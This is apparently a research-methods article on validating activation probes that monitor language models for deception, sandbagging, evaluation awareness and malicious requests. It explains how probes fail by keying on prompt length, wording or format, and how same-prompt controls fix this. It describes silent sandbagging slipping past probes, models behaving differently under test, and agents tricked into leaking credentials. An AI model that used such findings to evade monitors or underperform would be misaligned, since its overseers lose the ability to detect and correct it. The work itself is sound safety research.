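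AUROC could not have shown the change, because all 400 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer were in the right order before and after padding. It would have stayed at 1.000 until the lowest-scoring lie fell to the level of the highest-scoring honest answer. The significance test is also insensitive to the size of the gap. With 20 matched pairs, a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value of 1 in 2²⁰ whenever every lie scores above its honest partner, however small the differences. The p-value of about 10⁻⁶ that Nyoma reports therefore reflects the number of facts, not the size of the gap. The average difference per fact, with a confidence interval, and the smallest difference would have been more informative.

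Length's contribution may also be more than a quarter. The padding equalised the number of rows in the table, but repeated "Note:" tokens probably have similar activations, so they add fewer new patterns than the varied words of a role-play instruction. Ordinary sentences unrelated to lying would be a fairer filler.

Adding filler to the start of only the honest prompts also creates a new difference between the classes. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found that inserting meaningless tokens redistributes activations, mainly from the first layer, and that the effect on the other tokens is roughly an affine transformation (a fixed linear change plus a fixed shift). A linear probe can detect a shift common to all padded prompts. The kind of filler matters too. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), probes on averaged filler activations predicted the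 correct answer to a task better when the filler was animal names than when it was Fibonacci numbers. Nyoma's filler could not carry such information because it came before the question, but every later token could still attend to it.

For residual rank, this objection is fairly weak, because the filler moved the honest scores towards those of the lies and made the two classes harder to separate. The objection is much stronger for linear probes. Nyoma trained a probe on English lies and tested it on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones, after padding the honest prompts from an average of 42.8 tokens to 72.9 to match the lies. The AUROC was 1.000 in all four languages. Nyoma takes this as evidence that the probe detects deception and not length, but a probe that only recognised the filler would have scored just as well.

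Another of Nyoma's results suggests that filler can have a large effect. To move a probe between models, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. With padded honest prompts, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 still gave an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3-mini fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. If padding had only removed length information that the probe relied on, the AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe scored almost every honest answer above the lies, which requires a strong difference between them in the wrong direction. Nyoma does not establish the cause, but the filler is the obvious candidate, especially as padding left honest and deceptive examples much further apart in Phi-3-mini than in the other models.

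A better design would pad some examples of both classes, in varying amounts and with several kinds of filler, so that filler no longer predicts the label. The researcher can also score the same honest prompts with and without filler. If filler changes the deception score by nearly as much as the gap between honest answers and lies, the padded comparison is not a usable control.

### Which tokens to average

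Even with matched prompts, the researcher has to decide which answer tokens to include in the average. In an unreviewed experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this choice could reverse the effect of a change in format. The probes were trained on role-play lies and tested on 912 existing multiple-choice responses, including some examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The experimenter scored the original responses, then replaced each with a single template sentence that gave the same answer.

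| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, template sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The template raised the score by 0.207 when the probe averaged over the whole response and lowered it by 0.192 when the probe averaged over only the last four tokens. The difference between these changes was 0.400 (95% confidence interval 0.350 to 0.448). Length is only one possible reason for it. The template removed most of the variation in length, but it also removed the written reasoning, and each averaging rule had its own separately trained probe. The dataset a question came from also predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, so the probes may have picked up on the dataset. Because the template's apparent effect depends on the averaging rule, a reported AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. Repeating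 the test with a rule that takes the same number of tokens from every answer would also be useful.

### Inputs longer than the training data

Matching prompts for length controls for it only within the range of lengths in the dataset, and a deployed monitor may face much longer inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs, with attack prompts of under 10,000 tokens. To test them on long inputs, the researchers placed requests before, after or between large amounts of code, and the harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

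| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest rolling average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The first probe fails because of dilution. A 90-token request makes up one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so the surrounding code determines the average. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but the weights must add up to 1, and hundreds of thousands of small weights can together outweigh a few large ones.

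MultiMax avoids dilution by adding up the highest token score from each of its heads, which are separate sets of learned weights. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts would trigger it, compared with 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-average probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so one stray token is less likely to trigger it. Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

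The attention probe misses nearly nine in ten long attacks, but this failure was hard to predict from the short tests, where it missed only slightly more attacks than the rolling-average probe. The combined test error also obscured the failure, because it gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The difference in that error was small, at 3.53% for the attention probe and 2.64% for the rolling-average probe.

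Splitting the results into length bands reveals such failures. When Li and colleagues divided their sentences into ten groups by length, the probes' average errors in the nine shorter groups ranged from 0.26 statements too few to 0.97 too many. In the longest group, with 48 to 98 tokens, the probes undercounted by 1.53 to 2.27 statements on average. Bands also guard against a misleading overall AUROC. Suppose that 90 of 100 honest prompts are short, 90 of 100 deceptive prompts are long, and a probe only distinguishes short prompts from long ones. Its AUROC is 0.90 overall but 0.5 within each band.

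For each length band, the researcher should report the number of positive and negative examples, the AUROC of the probe and of token count, and whether the training data covered those lengths. The researcher should also report the rates of missed cases and false alarms at the one threshold the monitor will use, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. If every score in the long band rises by the same amount, the AUROC within that band stays the same, but the monitor may start to flag everything in it.

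## Checking for traces of tokenisation, format and wording

Two prompts with the same number of tokens can differ in which tokens they contain, in the layout and special markers around the text, and in the wording of the instruction. These differences leave a trace in the model's internal state, called the encoding fingerprint, before the model writes any of its answer. "Encoding" here means turning a prompt into tokens and vectors, not rewriting text in a different set of characters, as Base64 does.

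Every prompt leaves traces in the model's internal state, but they are a problem only if they predict the label. In Nyoma's padded comparison they did, because only the lies followed a role-play instruction. Wording is harder to control than length because no single number describes it, so researchers need several checks. The early checks take minutes, and the later ones require new prompts.

### Token IDs and the embedding layer

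Every token has an ID, which is its number in the model's vocabulary. The researcher lists the IDs at the position where the probe takes its activation and counts how often each one occurs in each class. Suppose 90 of 100 deceptive prompts end in a full stop and 10 in a question mark, while 20 of 100 honest prompts end in a full stop and 80 in a question mark. Guessing "deceptive" after every full stop and "honest" after every question mark is then right 85% of the time. This problem affects probes that read the last token of the user's message. Probes that read the final marker of the chat template avoid it, because templates usually end every prompt with the same markers.

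The next check is to train a probe on the embedding layer. A model begins by looking up a stored vector for each token ID, and at that point no information has moved between tokens. The vector at a given position depends only on the token there, except in some older models that also add a vector for the position. A probe that scores well on it has only learned which tokens go with which class. If the probe averages over *n* tokens with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, its score is

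s = w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b = (w·e₁ + … + w·eₙ)/n + b

Each token adds a fixed amount to the sum whatever its order or context, so this probe is a form of word-count baseline.

Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found a confound in their own results this way in *MIRAGE*, a workshop paper. They study agents that an attacker has tricked into leaking passwords or keys, often disguised in a text encoding. One type of probe they use reads the last token of the prompt, before the agent acts. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with 20 malicious and 20 harmless prompts, all of which led the agent to use a tool. They trained a separate probe at the embedding layer and at each of the 28 later layers, and all 29 probes had an AUROC of 1.000.

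The perfect score at the embedding layer was suspicious, because nothing there can represent a plan. The probe could only be using the last token. When Revankar and colleagues checked, the malicious prompts ended in 13 different tokens and the harmless ones in 5, with no overlap. Malicious prompts tended to end in text such as an email address or file name, and harmless ones in phrases such as "print the result". This also cast doubt on the other 28 scores, because the last token's embedding remains part of the residual stream at every later layer and any of the probes might have relied on it.

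They then added a block of credentials to the harmless prompts, because only the malicious prompts had contained one. They also replaced the end of every prompt with the same sentence.

| Prompts | AUROC, embedding layer | Layers 1–28, average | Layers 1–28, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credentials in both classes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Same final sentence | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
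| Both changes | 0.500 | 0.977 | 0.963 |

The embedding-layer score had to be 0.500, because if the last token is the same in every prompt, so is its embedding, and every pair of examples is tied. This score confirms that the change worked and that the last token had accounted for the whole embedding-layer score. The high scores at later layers show that the probes there can work without the last token or the credentials block. Overfitting is also unlikely to explain these scores, since probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.510.

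However, the later scores do not establish that the probes detect a plan to leak credentials, because the rest of the wording still differs between malicious and harmless prompts, and a single layer of attention can carry that difference to the last token. With both changes, the average AUROC was 1.000 in the first nine layers and 0.967 in the last ten. A decision that the model computes step by step should become easier to detect with depth, although 40 prompts are too few for the decline to mean much. A word-count baseline on the matched prompts would help show how much the wording explains.

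In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a probe trained on both ally and rival trials identified the bit perfectly by layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B when the prompt stated it. Jayabahu reports that when the model had to infer the bit instead, a probe trained the same way stayed at chance through layer 16. Success in the earliest layers therefore suggests that the probe is picking up something the prompt states outright.

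### The last prompt token

For a detector that normally reads the answer, the researcher should also train a probe at the last prompt token and test it at every layer. This shows how much of the detector's score can be achieved before the model starts its answer. If the probe scores highly, the prompts may differ in a way that predicts the label, or the model may already represent what it is about to do, as it does to some extent with the length of its answer. The checks on wording described below help to distinguish these two explanations.

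A control score near chance is more reassuring. Glover's self-published *Caught and Corrected* describes uninstructed deception in 48 scenarios that give a model a reason to hide something, such as a sales assistant whose product has a defect. Another language model graded about 6,900 responses from four models. A probe on the answer tokens ranked deceptive responses above honest ones from the same scenario with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, depending on the model. A control probe at the final prompt token scored 0.45 to 0.59.

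This makes it unlikely that the answer probe relied on anything a linear probe could detect at the end of the prompt. But the control covers only one position. The trace of an instruction can reach the answer tokens directly through the KV cache, even if it is weak at the final token, which is often a template marker. A linear probe can also miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly, and any probe can miss information if it has too few training examples. If a difference in wording shifts the activations one way in half the scenarios and the opposite way in the rest, a single probe may find nothing.

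The control also misses any difference that first appears in the answer. Deceptive answers may use different words from honest ones, or be longer. In Glover's experiment, a probe given only length scored 0.58 to 0.68, so length accounted for at most a small part of the result there. If both answers follow an identical prompt, the activations at the end of the prompt are also identical, so the control must score at chance.

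A chance-level result is more convincing if it holds at other prompt positions, especially the end of the instruction, and with a nonlinear classifier. Researchers can also train the same kind of probe, on the same number of examples, to predict something that certainly differs between the prompts, such as the type of scenario. If that probe also fails, the original result means little.

### Changing the template or style

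In a template swap, the researcher keeps the question and changes what surrounds it, such as the chat markers, the order of the parts or the wording of the instruction. The most useful swaps break the link between the template and the label, for instance by putting honest answers inside a role-play frame that had appeared only with lies.

The researcher must decide whether to retrain the probe for each template, and this choice can reverse the result. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts for the secret-bit game and trained a probe on the ally trials under one of them. Without retraining, this probe had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. When Jayabahu retrained the probe on ally trials for each prompt, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one prompt the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the original scored 0.986, although both were perfectly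 accurate on new ally trials. This difference came from the probes, not from a reversal in the model's representation of the bit, as the retrained scores alone would suggest. To test a particular detector, the researcher should leave it unchanged.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, changed the style of the answers. The probes were trained on the activations of Gemma 3 models of four sizes, which had answered 1,000 factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts, and all had AUROCs of at least 0.998. When Kumar told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, robotic or sarcastic, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the model with 4 billion parameters and to 0.485 for the one with 27 billion. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983 respectively, and Kumar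 concludes that the original probes failed because their training data was too narrow.

For the larger model, most of the recovery comes from a change of layer rather than from varied training. Kumar measured the collapse at layer 27, then chose the layer again for the second experiment and measured the recovery at layer 34. On the four styles kept out of training, the original type of probe averages 0.485 at layer 27 but 0.921 at layer 34. Varied training raises the layer 34 average to 0.983, a real but much smaller improvement. On the unstyled test data, the AUROC was at least 0.993 at both layers, so there was little sign that layer 27 was fragile.

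It is also doubtful that these probes detect lying. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The original probe for the largest model separated these failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for successful lies. Kumar acknowledges that the probe seems to recognise the deceptive system prompt, and thinks this is also the more likely explanation for the success of varied training. Training on varied styles can stop a probe from depending on style, but it could not separate the prompt's trace from the act of lying, because every deceptive example had a deceptive system prompt.

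### Removing the words that state the label

Bajwa and Poesio keep label words out of the tokens that the probe reads, but this does not stop those words from influencing the tokens' activations through attention. In their pairs, built from 306 true facts, the same unfinished statement follows either the honest or the deceptive system prompt. The probe reads identical tokens in both classes, so a check of the embedding layer would score at chance. The statement stops five words before its end, so the model has not yet told the truth or lied. The probe could be learning, at least partly, an intention to deceive, or only a trace of the word "deceptive", and the pairs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

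Writing prompts more carefully reduces the fingerprint but does not remove this problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses system prompts that differ by as little as one word, such as "fundamentally truthful" and "fundamentally deceptive". These two prompts have the same layout and nearly the same vocabulary and length, but the word that differs is the label itself.

In a stricter test, the researcher removes the instruction, places the model's original answer after a neutral prompt and recomputes the activations. The instruction can then affect the probe only through the words of the answer. However, the model is now processing a lie that it did not produce in response to that prompt, so a lower score may mean either that the probe depended on the instruction or that the deceptive state is no longer present.

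In *MIRAGE*, a probe that used Qwen2.5-7B's activations while the model wrote encoded text recognised types of encoding absent from its training data with an average AUROC of 0.997. Revankar and colleagues then passed the finished responses through the same model and trained a second probe on the new activations. Its average AUROC was 0.903. They attribute the gap to processes that occur only during generation, but a transformer computes the same activations for a text whether it is writing or reading it, as long as the preceding text is the same. A likelier cause is that the second run included only the responses and left out the prompt, which asked for encoded text. Differences in how the two probes averaged over tokens and layers may also have contributed.

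*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports tests of probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias in which the researchers filtered out tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. This training may change a model in other ways, so missing text may not explain the whole gap. Still, 0.51 is barely above chance, and silent underperformance is the kind of behaviour people want white-box monitors to detect.

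### Rewriting content in the other class's format

The most demanding check is to rewrite an example so that it looks like the other class but keeps its meaning. Devbunova applied this check to probes for evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Such probes matter because a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, often with lettered answer options.

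Devbunova took benchmark questions from three well-known test sets and user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. After matching the two groups for length, she trained probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model then rewrote the user messages in three versions: one with the benchmark layout and a conversational tone, one with free-form text and an academic tone, and one with both the benchmark layout and an academic tone. The probe classified 94.5% of the first version as evaluation, almost none of the second and about 90% of the third, so it was evidently responding to the layout and not to the tone.

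She then trained a second probe on data where format no longer predicted the label. This data included the rewritten user messages and, as examples of casual evaluation prompts, opening lines from a dialogue test called MuTual. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Intended label | Original probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
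| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The original probe's failure is easier to interpret than the second probe's success. Devbunova takes that success as evidence that the probe learned to recognise evaluation once it could no longer rely on format. But all the ordinary messages, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the probe may have learned the typical subjects of ShareGPT conversations. Length may also have helped, because Devbunova matched it only for the original pair of groups, and the MuTual lines were shorter. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, so the second probe had not learned a general sign of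 evaluation.

Rewriting can introduce traces of its own. When the language model converted a message to benchmark format, it sometimes filled in an answer. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the original probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Had she left them in, she would have underestimated how much the probe depended on format.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that detect malicious requests. The probes had an accuracy above 98% on held-out examples from the datasets used in training. A simple classifier based on short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, and probes at the first layer after the embedding reached 94% to 98%, which suggested that the probes might be relying on wording. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious requests with harmless ones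 while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

Probes from three models correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned requests as harmless and flagged the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased cleaned requests from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious requests. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

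The cleaned requests are strong evidence that the probes respond to form. The paraphrases are weaker evidence, because a probe that treats anything unfamiliar as harmless would also classify them correctly. Other results in the paper suggest that this is partly what happened. On datasets not used in training, the probes recognised 79% to 95% of harmless requests but at most 43% of malicious ones. Paraphrasing the original malicious requests as well would test this directly. Reporting AUROC would also help, since accuracy on a single class can collapse just because all the scores have moved across the threshold.

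When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly, including malicious datasets on which the probes had failed. The information about harmfulness was therefore available to the models, and the probes failed because of what they had learned from their training examples.

### When a monitor may use the text

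If a monitor will have access to the system prompt or the written reasoning once deployed, there may be no reason to withhold it in testing. Kumar makes a related argument that probes that recognise a deceptive system prompt could serve as "intent monitors", which flag that a model is operating under deceptive instructions even when its answer happens to be correct. The case for including the prompt is stronger for detectors of malicious requests, because the prompt is what they are meant to classify. The problem with Wang and colleagues' probes was that they relied on the wrong features of the prompt.

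This defence holds when the text relates to the behaviour in use as it did in the test. An attacker who wants an agent to leak a password has to put the instruction somewhere in the agent's input, so the input should contain some textual evidence, though not any particular wording. When a model hides its own mistake without being told to, there is no such instruction. A probe that learned to recognise role-play prompts would then have nothing to detect, however well it did in the experiment. A model may state its plan in its written reasoning, but a monitor that relies on this will fail when the model does not, as the near-chance result for silent sandbagging suggests.

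Even then, the probe is useful only if it is more accurate or needs less compute than a text-based baseline. If the evidence is a system prompt the operator wrote, the operator already knows whether it contains an instruction to lie. Researchers who expect their monitor to face both kinds of case should report its score with and without the revealing text.

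## Comparing different behaviours on the same prompt

The checks on tokens, format and wording each deal with one kind of difference between prompts, so a difference that nobody thought of may remain after all of them. The same-prompt control removes every such difference by comparing different behaviours on an identical prompt. This is possible because sampling is random, so a model may lie in one answer and tell the truth in another to the same prompt.

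The procedure has four steps.

1. Sample many answers to each prompt, keeping the whole input identical, including the system prompt and any date that the software inserts.
2. Label each answer by what the model did, not by what the prompt asked it to do.
3. Keep only the prompts that produced both behaviours.
4. Score every answer with the detector, and compare each deceptive answer only with the honest answers to the same prompt.

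When two answers to the same prompt are compared, any part of the detector's score that depends only on the prompt is the same for both and cancels out. This controls for everything in the prompt, including features the researcher never listed, whereas pairing examples of equal length controls only for token count.

### Within-prompt AUROC

Suppose that *k* prompts produced both behaviours, and that prompt *i* gave *mᵢ* deceptive answers and *nᵢ* honest ones, which makes *mᵢnᵢ* pairs. Let *Cᵢ* be the number of those pairs in which the deceptive answer scores higher, with ties counting as half. Then

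within-prompt AUROC = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ) / (m₁n₁ + m₂n₂ + … + mₖnₖ)

A detector that only recognises the prompt can still score highly on the ordinary, pooled AUROC, which compares every lie with every honest answer. Suppose prompt A gives 9 lies and 1 honest answer, prompt B gives 1 lie and 9 honest answers, and the detector scores every answer to A as 1 and every answer to B as 0. In 81 of the 100 pairs, a lie from A outscores an honest answer from B. In one pair, the lie from B scores below the honest answer from A. The other 18 pairs are ties, which count as half each, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. The within-prompt AUROC uses only pairs in which both answers come from the same prompt. These are the 18 ties, so it is 9/18, or 0.5.

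Prompts with an even split of lies and honest answers have the most influence on this measure, because 10 of each make 100 pairs, while 19 lies and 1 honest answer make only 19. Averaging each prompt's AUROC gives every prompt equal weight, but a prompt with a single lie then adds a lot of noise. Pairs that share an answer are not independent, so researchers should compute margins of error by resampling whole prompts.

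Pooling can have a large effect on AUROC. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be true and used low reported belief as a sign of deception. For GPT-OSS-20B on one benchmark, this signal had an AUROC of 0.600 when the prompts did not request false answers, and 0.886 when the researchers added prompts that did. Part of the rise may come from telling the two kinds of prompt apart, and part from instructed lies being easier to detect. On another benchmark, pooling lowered the signal's AUROC for Qwen3-32B from 0.864 to 0.797. Even the 0.600 for GPT-OSS-20B is not a within-prompt AUROC, because the questions still differed.

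A detector can also do well within prompts and badly across them. Suppose a lie and an honest answer score 5 and 4 on one prompt, and 2 and 1 on another. The within-prompt AUROC is 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because the honest answer to the first prompt scores higher than the lie on the second. A deployed monitor normally applies one threshold to all prompts, so researchers should report both measures.

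### Detectors that read the prompt

Activations at the end of a prompt do not depend on the answer that follows. A detector that reads only these activations gives every answer to the same prompt the same score, so its within-prompt AUROC must be exactly 0.5. Any other value indicates a fault in the experiment. For example, the prompts may not have been identical, or the software may have processed them in different batches and introduced rounding differences that broke the ties.

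A score of 0.5 therefore does not count against such a detector. It may still predict very well how often the model will lie, which would be useful for early warning. In the example, 0.90 is the highest pooled AUROC that any detector reading the prompt could reach, because the best it can do is rank A above B. The appropriate test for this detector compares its scores with the share of lies on each of many new prompts and checks whether a text baseline predicts that share equally well.

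Jayabahu tried to separate an instruction's wording from the behaviour it produced, but the probe read the last prompt token, so no experiment could hold the text fixed and vary the behaviour. Jayabahu instead tried instructions with closely matched wording. These made the model lie to rivals in about 56% to 59% of trials, compared with 80.5% for the original instruction, so either the wording or the less frequent lying could explain the difference in the probe's score.

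### Finding prompts that produce both behaviours

If a model lies on a prompt with probability *q*, the chance that *r* answers include both lies and honest answers is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For ten answers, this is over 99% when the model lies half the time, 40% when it lies 5% of the time and 10% when it lies 1% of the time. With 100 answers, the chance in the 1% case rises to 63%. But more sampling helps little if the model almost always behaves the same way. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, Qwen2.5-14B obeyed the instruction to deceive in all 1,490 trials.

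The remaining prompts are also a selected group, since they include only those on which the model sometimes lies and sometimes doesn't. Prompts on which it always lies are excluded. A monitor may matter most on those excluded prompts, and the signs of deception there may be stronger, weaker or different.

Labelling errors make the selection worse, because they can make a prompt seem to produce both behaviours when it produces only one. If a grader mislabels 5% of answers at random, a prompt on which the model always lies has a 40% chance of seeming to produce both behaviours in ten answers. The answers labelled honest are then all lies. Disagreement between graders suggests that this is a real risk. When Asad and colleagues had four language models label the same 600 responses as deceptive or not, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 69.5% to 89.8%. A researcher can reduce the problem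 by checking by hand the answers with the less common label on each prompt.

### What still differs between the answers

Two answers to the same prompt have identical activations until the first token at which they differ. The control therefore rules out the prompt as an explanation, but not the text of the answer. If the honest answer to a question about France's capital is "Paris" and the lie is "Lyon", a probe could separate them by recognising a false or improbable answer.

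The text baselines are therefore still necessary, now with their scores computed within prompts. Honest mistakes are another comparison, because if the detector scores them as highly as lies, it is probably responding to falsehood or uncertainty.

The sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio use has a similar safeguard. In each example, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, and the reply either agrees or disagrees. When the belief is false, the sycophantic reply agrees and the non-sycophantic one corrects it, so a probe trained only on such pairs might learn to detect agreement instead of sycophancy. The data therefore also includes examples in which the user is right and the reply honestly agrees. These make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, and a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify them.

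Same-prompt pairs are also useful for training. Suppose again that lying shifts the activation by *a* and the role-play instruction shifts it by *c*. The activations for both answers to a prompt include *c*, so subtracting the honest one from the deceptive one leaves *a* plus any effect of the answers' different wording. This may be why the probe trained on such pairs kept its score in von Klinski and colleagues' persona test.

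### Identical answers after different instructions

The reverse design keeps the answer and changes the prompt. Bajwa and Poesio use test sets of both kinds. In AI Liar, each of 27 scenarios appears twice with the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer honest or deceptive, so the answer's text cannot separate the classes. In Roleplaying, each of 371 scenarios has a single prompt followed by one honest and one deceptive answer, so the prompt cannot separate them. Doing well on both sets is better evidence than doing well on either, but a probe could still rely on the prompt in AI Liar and on the answer's text in Roleplaying.

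Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* to train a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. Each pair places the same inserted statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to predict which instruction was given. Each statement appears equally often in both classes, so the probe cannot learn from these labels whether a statement is true. A high score shows that the instruction influences the activations at the answer tokens, but not which aspect of the instruction the probe detects. Bajwa and Poesio later reused the design of these pairs.

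The choice of instructions has a large effect on the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different system prompts, facts, layers and rules for choosing answer tokens, then tested them all on the same examples. System-prompt design explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the token rule. On Llama-3.3-70B, the system prompt explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the study varied each choice, and it tried only three layers on Gemma.

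The researchers conclude that deception takes different forms and that each instruction captures the intent behind some of them. If all these instructions put the model into one common deceptive state, and the probes detected that state, the wording should matter much less than it does. For example, an instruction pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on one set of pressured answers from 0.374 to 0.697. The researchers selected this pair using its results on the same set, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Each probe may also partly learn the wording of its own instructions. Naming a different form of deception changes the wording too, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Some of the pairs vary only the phrasing, and analysing those separately would help.

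### When "told to lie" and "lied" are the same label

A deception monitor should detect whether a model is lying, but the labels in instruction pairs record whether it was told to lie. If the model always obeys, the two are identical on every example, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. No amount of data from such a model can show which of the two a probe has learned.

For a model that sometimes disobeys, Jayabahu derives how often the labels agree. Let *h* be the share of lies under the honest instruction and *d* the share under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of examples under each instruction,

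agreement = ½[(1 − h) + d]

The labels agree when the model tells the truth under the honest instruction or lies under the deceptive one. Jayabahu measured how often each happened in the secret-bit game, using only trials where the deceptive instruction called for a lie.

| Model and strength of instruction | Lies under honest instruction | Lies under deceptive instruction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
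| Gemma-2-9B, standard | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B, softened | 0% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 11.8% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hint | 0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, hint | 0% | 3.8% | 51.9% |

The calculation requires only a record of what the model did, not a probe. Jayabahu found that none of the four most similar published methods reports both rates.

Probes can distinguish deceptive instructions from honest ones even when there is no lie to detect. Jayabahu made instruction pairs in which the inserted answers gave no value for the secret bit, so no answer could be false. Probes on two models still separated the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when the test examples came from the same rounds of the game as the training examples. When both the rounds and the instruction wordings were new, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.95, although these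 probes also had less training data.

One could reply that the instruction creates an intention to deceive, and that the probe detects this intention whatever answer the researcher inserts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues provide some support for this. They also tested their probe in settings where the model deceived without an inserted answer, such as by concealing insider trading. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. But as Jayabahu points out, they acknowledge that the probe's score depends partly on whether the scenario is related to deception, not only on whether the response is deceptive. Comparing responses to the same prompt would cancel out that part of the score.

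A weaker version of the control keeps only the instruction fixed. Among trials with the deceptive instruction, the researcher compares those where the model lied with those where it disobeyed and told the truth. The model must disobey often enough to make this comparison possible. If it obeys on a fraction *d* of trials, the researcher needs 25/(1 − *d*) trials to expect 25 truthful answers, which is 500 trials when *d* is 95% and 2,500 when it is 99%.

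Jayabahu tried this with Gemma-2-9B and five wordings of the instructions, training a probe on four wordings at a time and testing it on the fifth. At layers 24 and 32, the probes detected the deceptive instruction in the new wording with an AUROC of at least 0.974, so they had learned more than particular words. But they did not consistently detect lying. Only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers. At the final layer, the AUROC for scoring lies above truthful answers was 0.607 on one of these and 0.080 on the other. At layer 24, the figures were 0.781 and 0.394. Whether the probes tended to score lies higher or lower than truthful answers therefore depended on the wordings used for training and testing.

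These probes read the last prompt token, and the model's answer in the secret-bit game is the more probable of two letters. Each prompt therefore has only one outcome, so the full same-prompt control is impossible here. The comparison held the instruction fixed, but other details of the prompts varied.

### Pairs with the same label

When few prompts produce both behaviours, a researcher can instead measure how much the prompt alone changes the detector's score. Asad and colleagues compared answers to the same scenario under system prompts that did and did not ask for a false answer. A separate language model labelled each answer as deceptive or not. Some pairs contained one deceptive answer, while others contained two or none. When both answers in a pair have the same label, a consistent difference in score cannot come from the label, so the prompt is the likely cause.

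The researchers trained their probes on a different task, using a model's activations just before it judged whether a finished response was deceptive. When the model saw the answer without its written reasoning, the probes had cross-validated AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. The researchers then applied the probes to the model's activations while it wrote its own responses, averaging over all the tokens. The table gives the share of pairs in which the deceptive answer scored higher. For pairs with the same label, it gives the share in which the answer to the prompt that asked for a falsehood scored higher.

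| Model and probe | One answer deceptive | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, difference of means | 0.658 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3-32B, logistic regression | 0.685 | 0.566 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, difference of means | 0.673 | 0.695 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, logistic regression | 0.682 | 0.671 |

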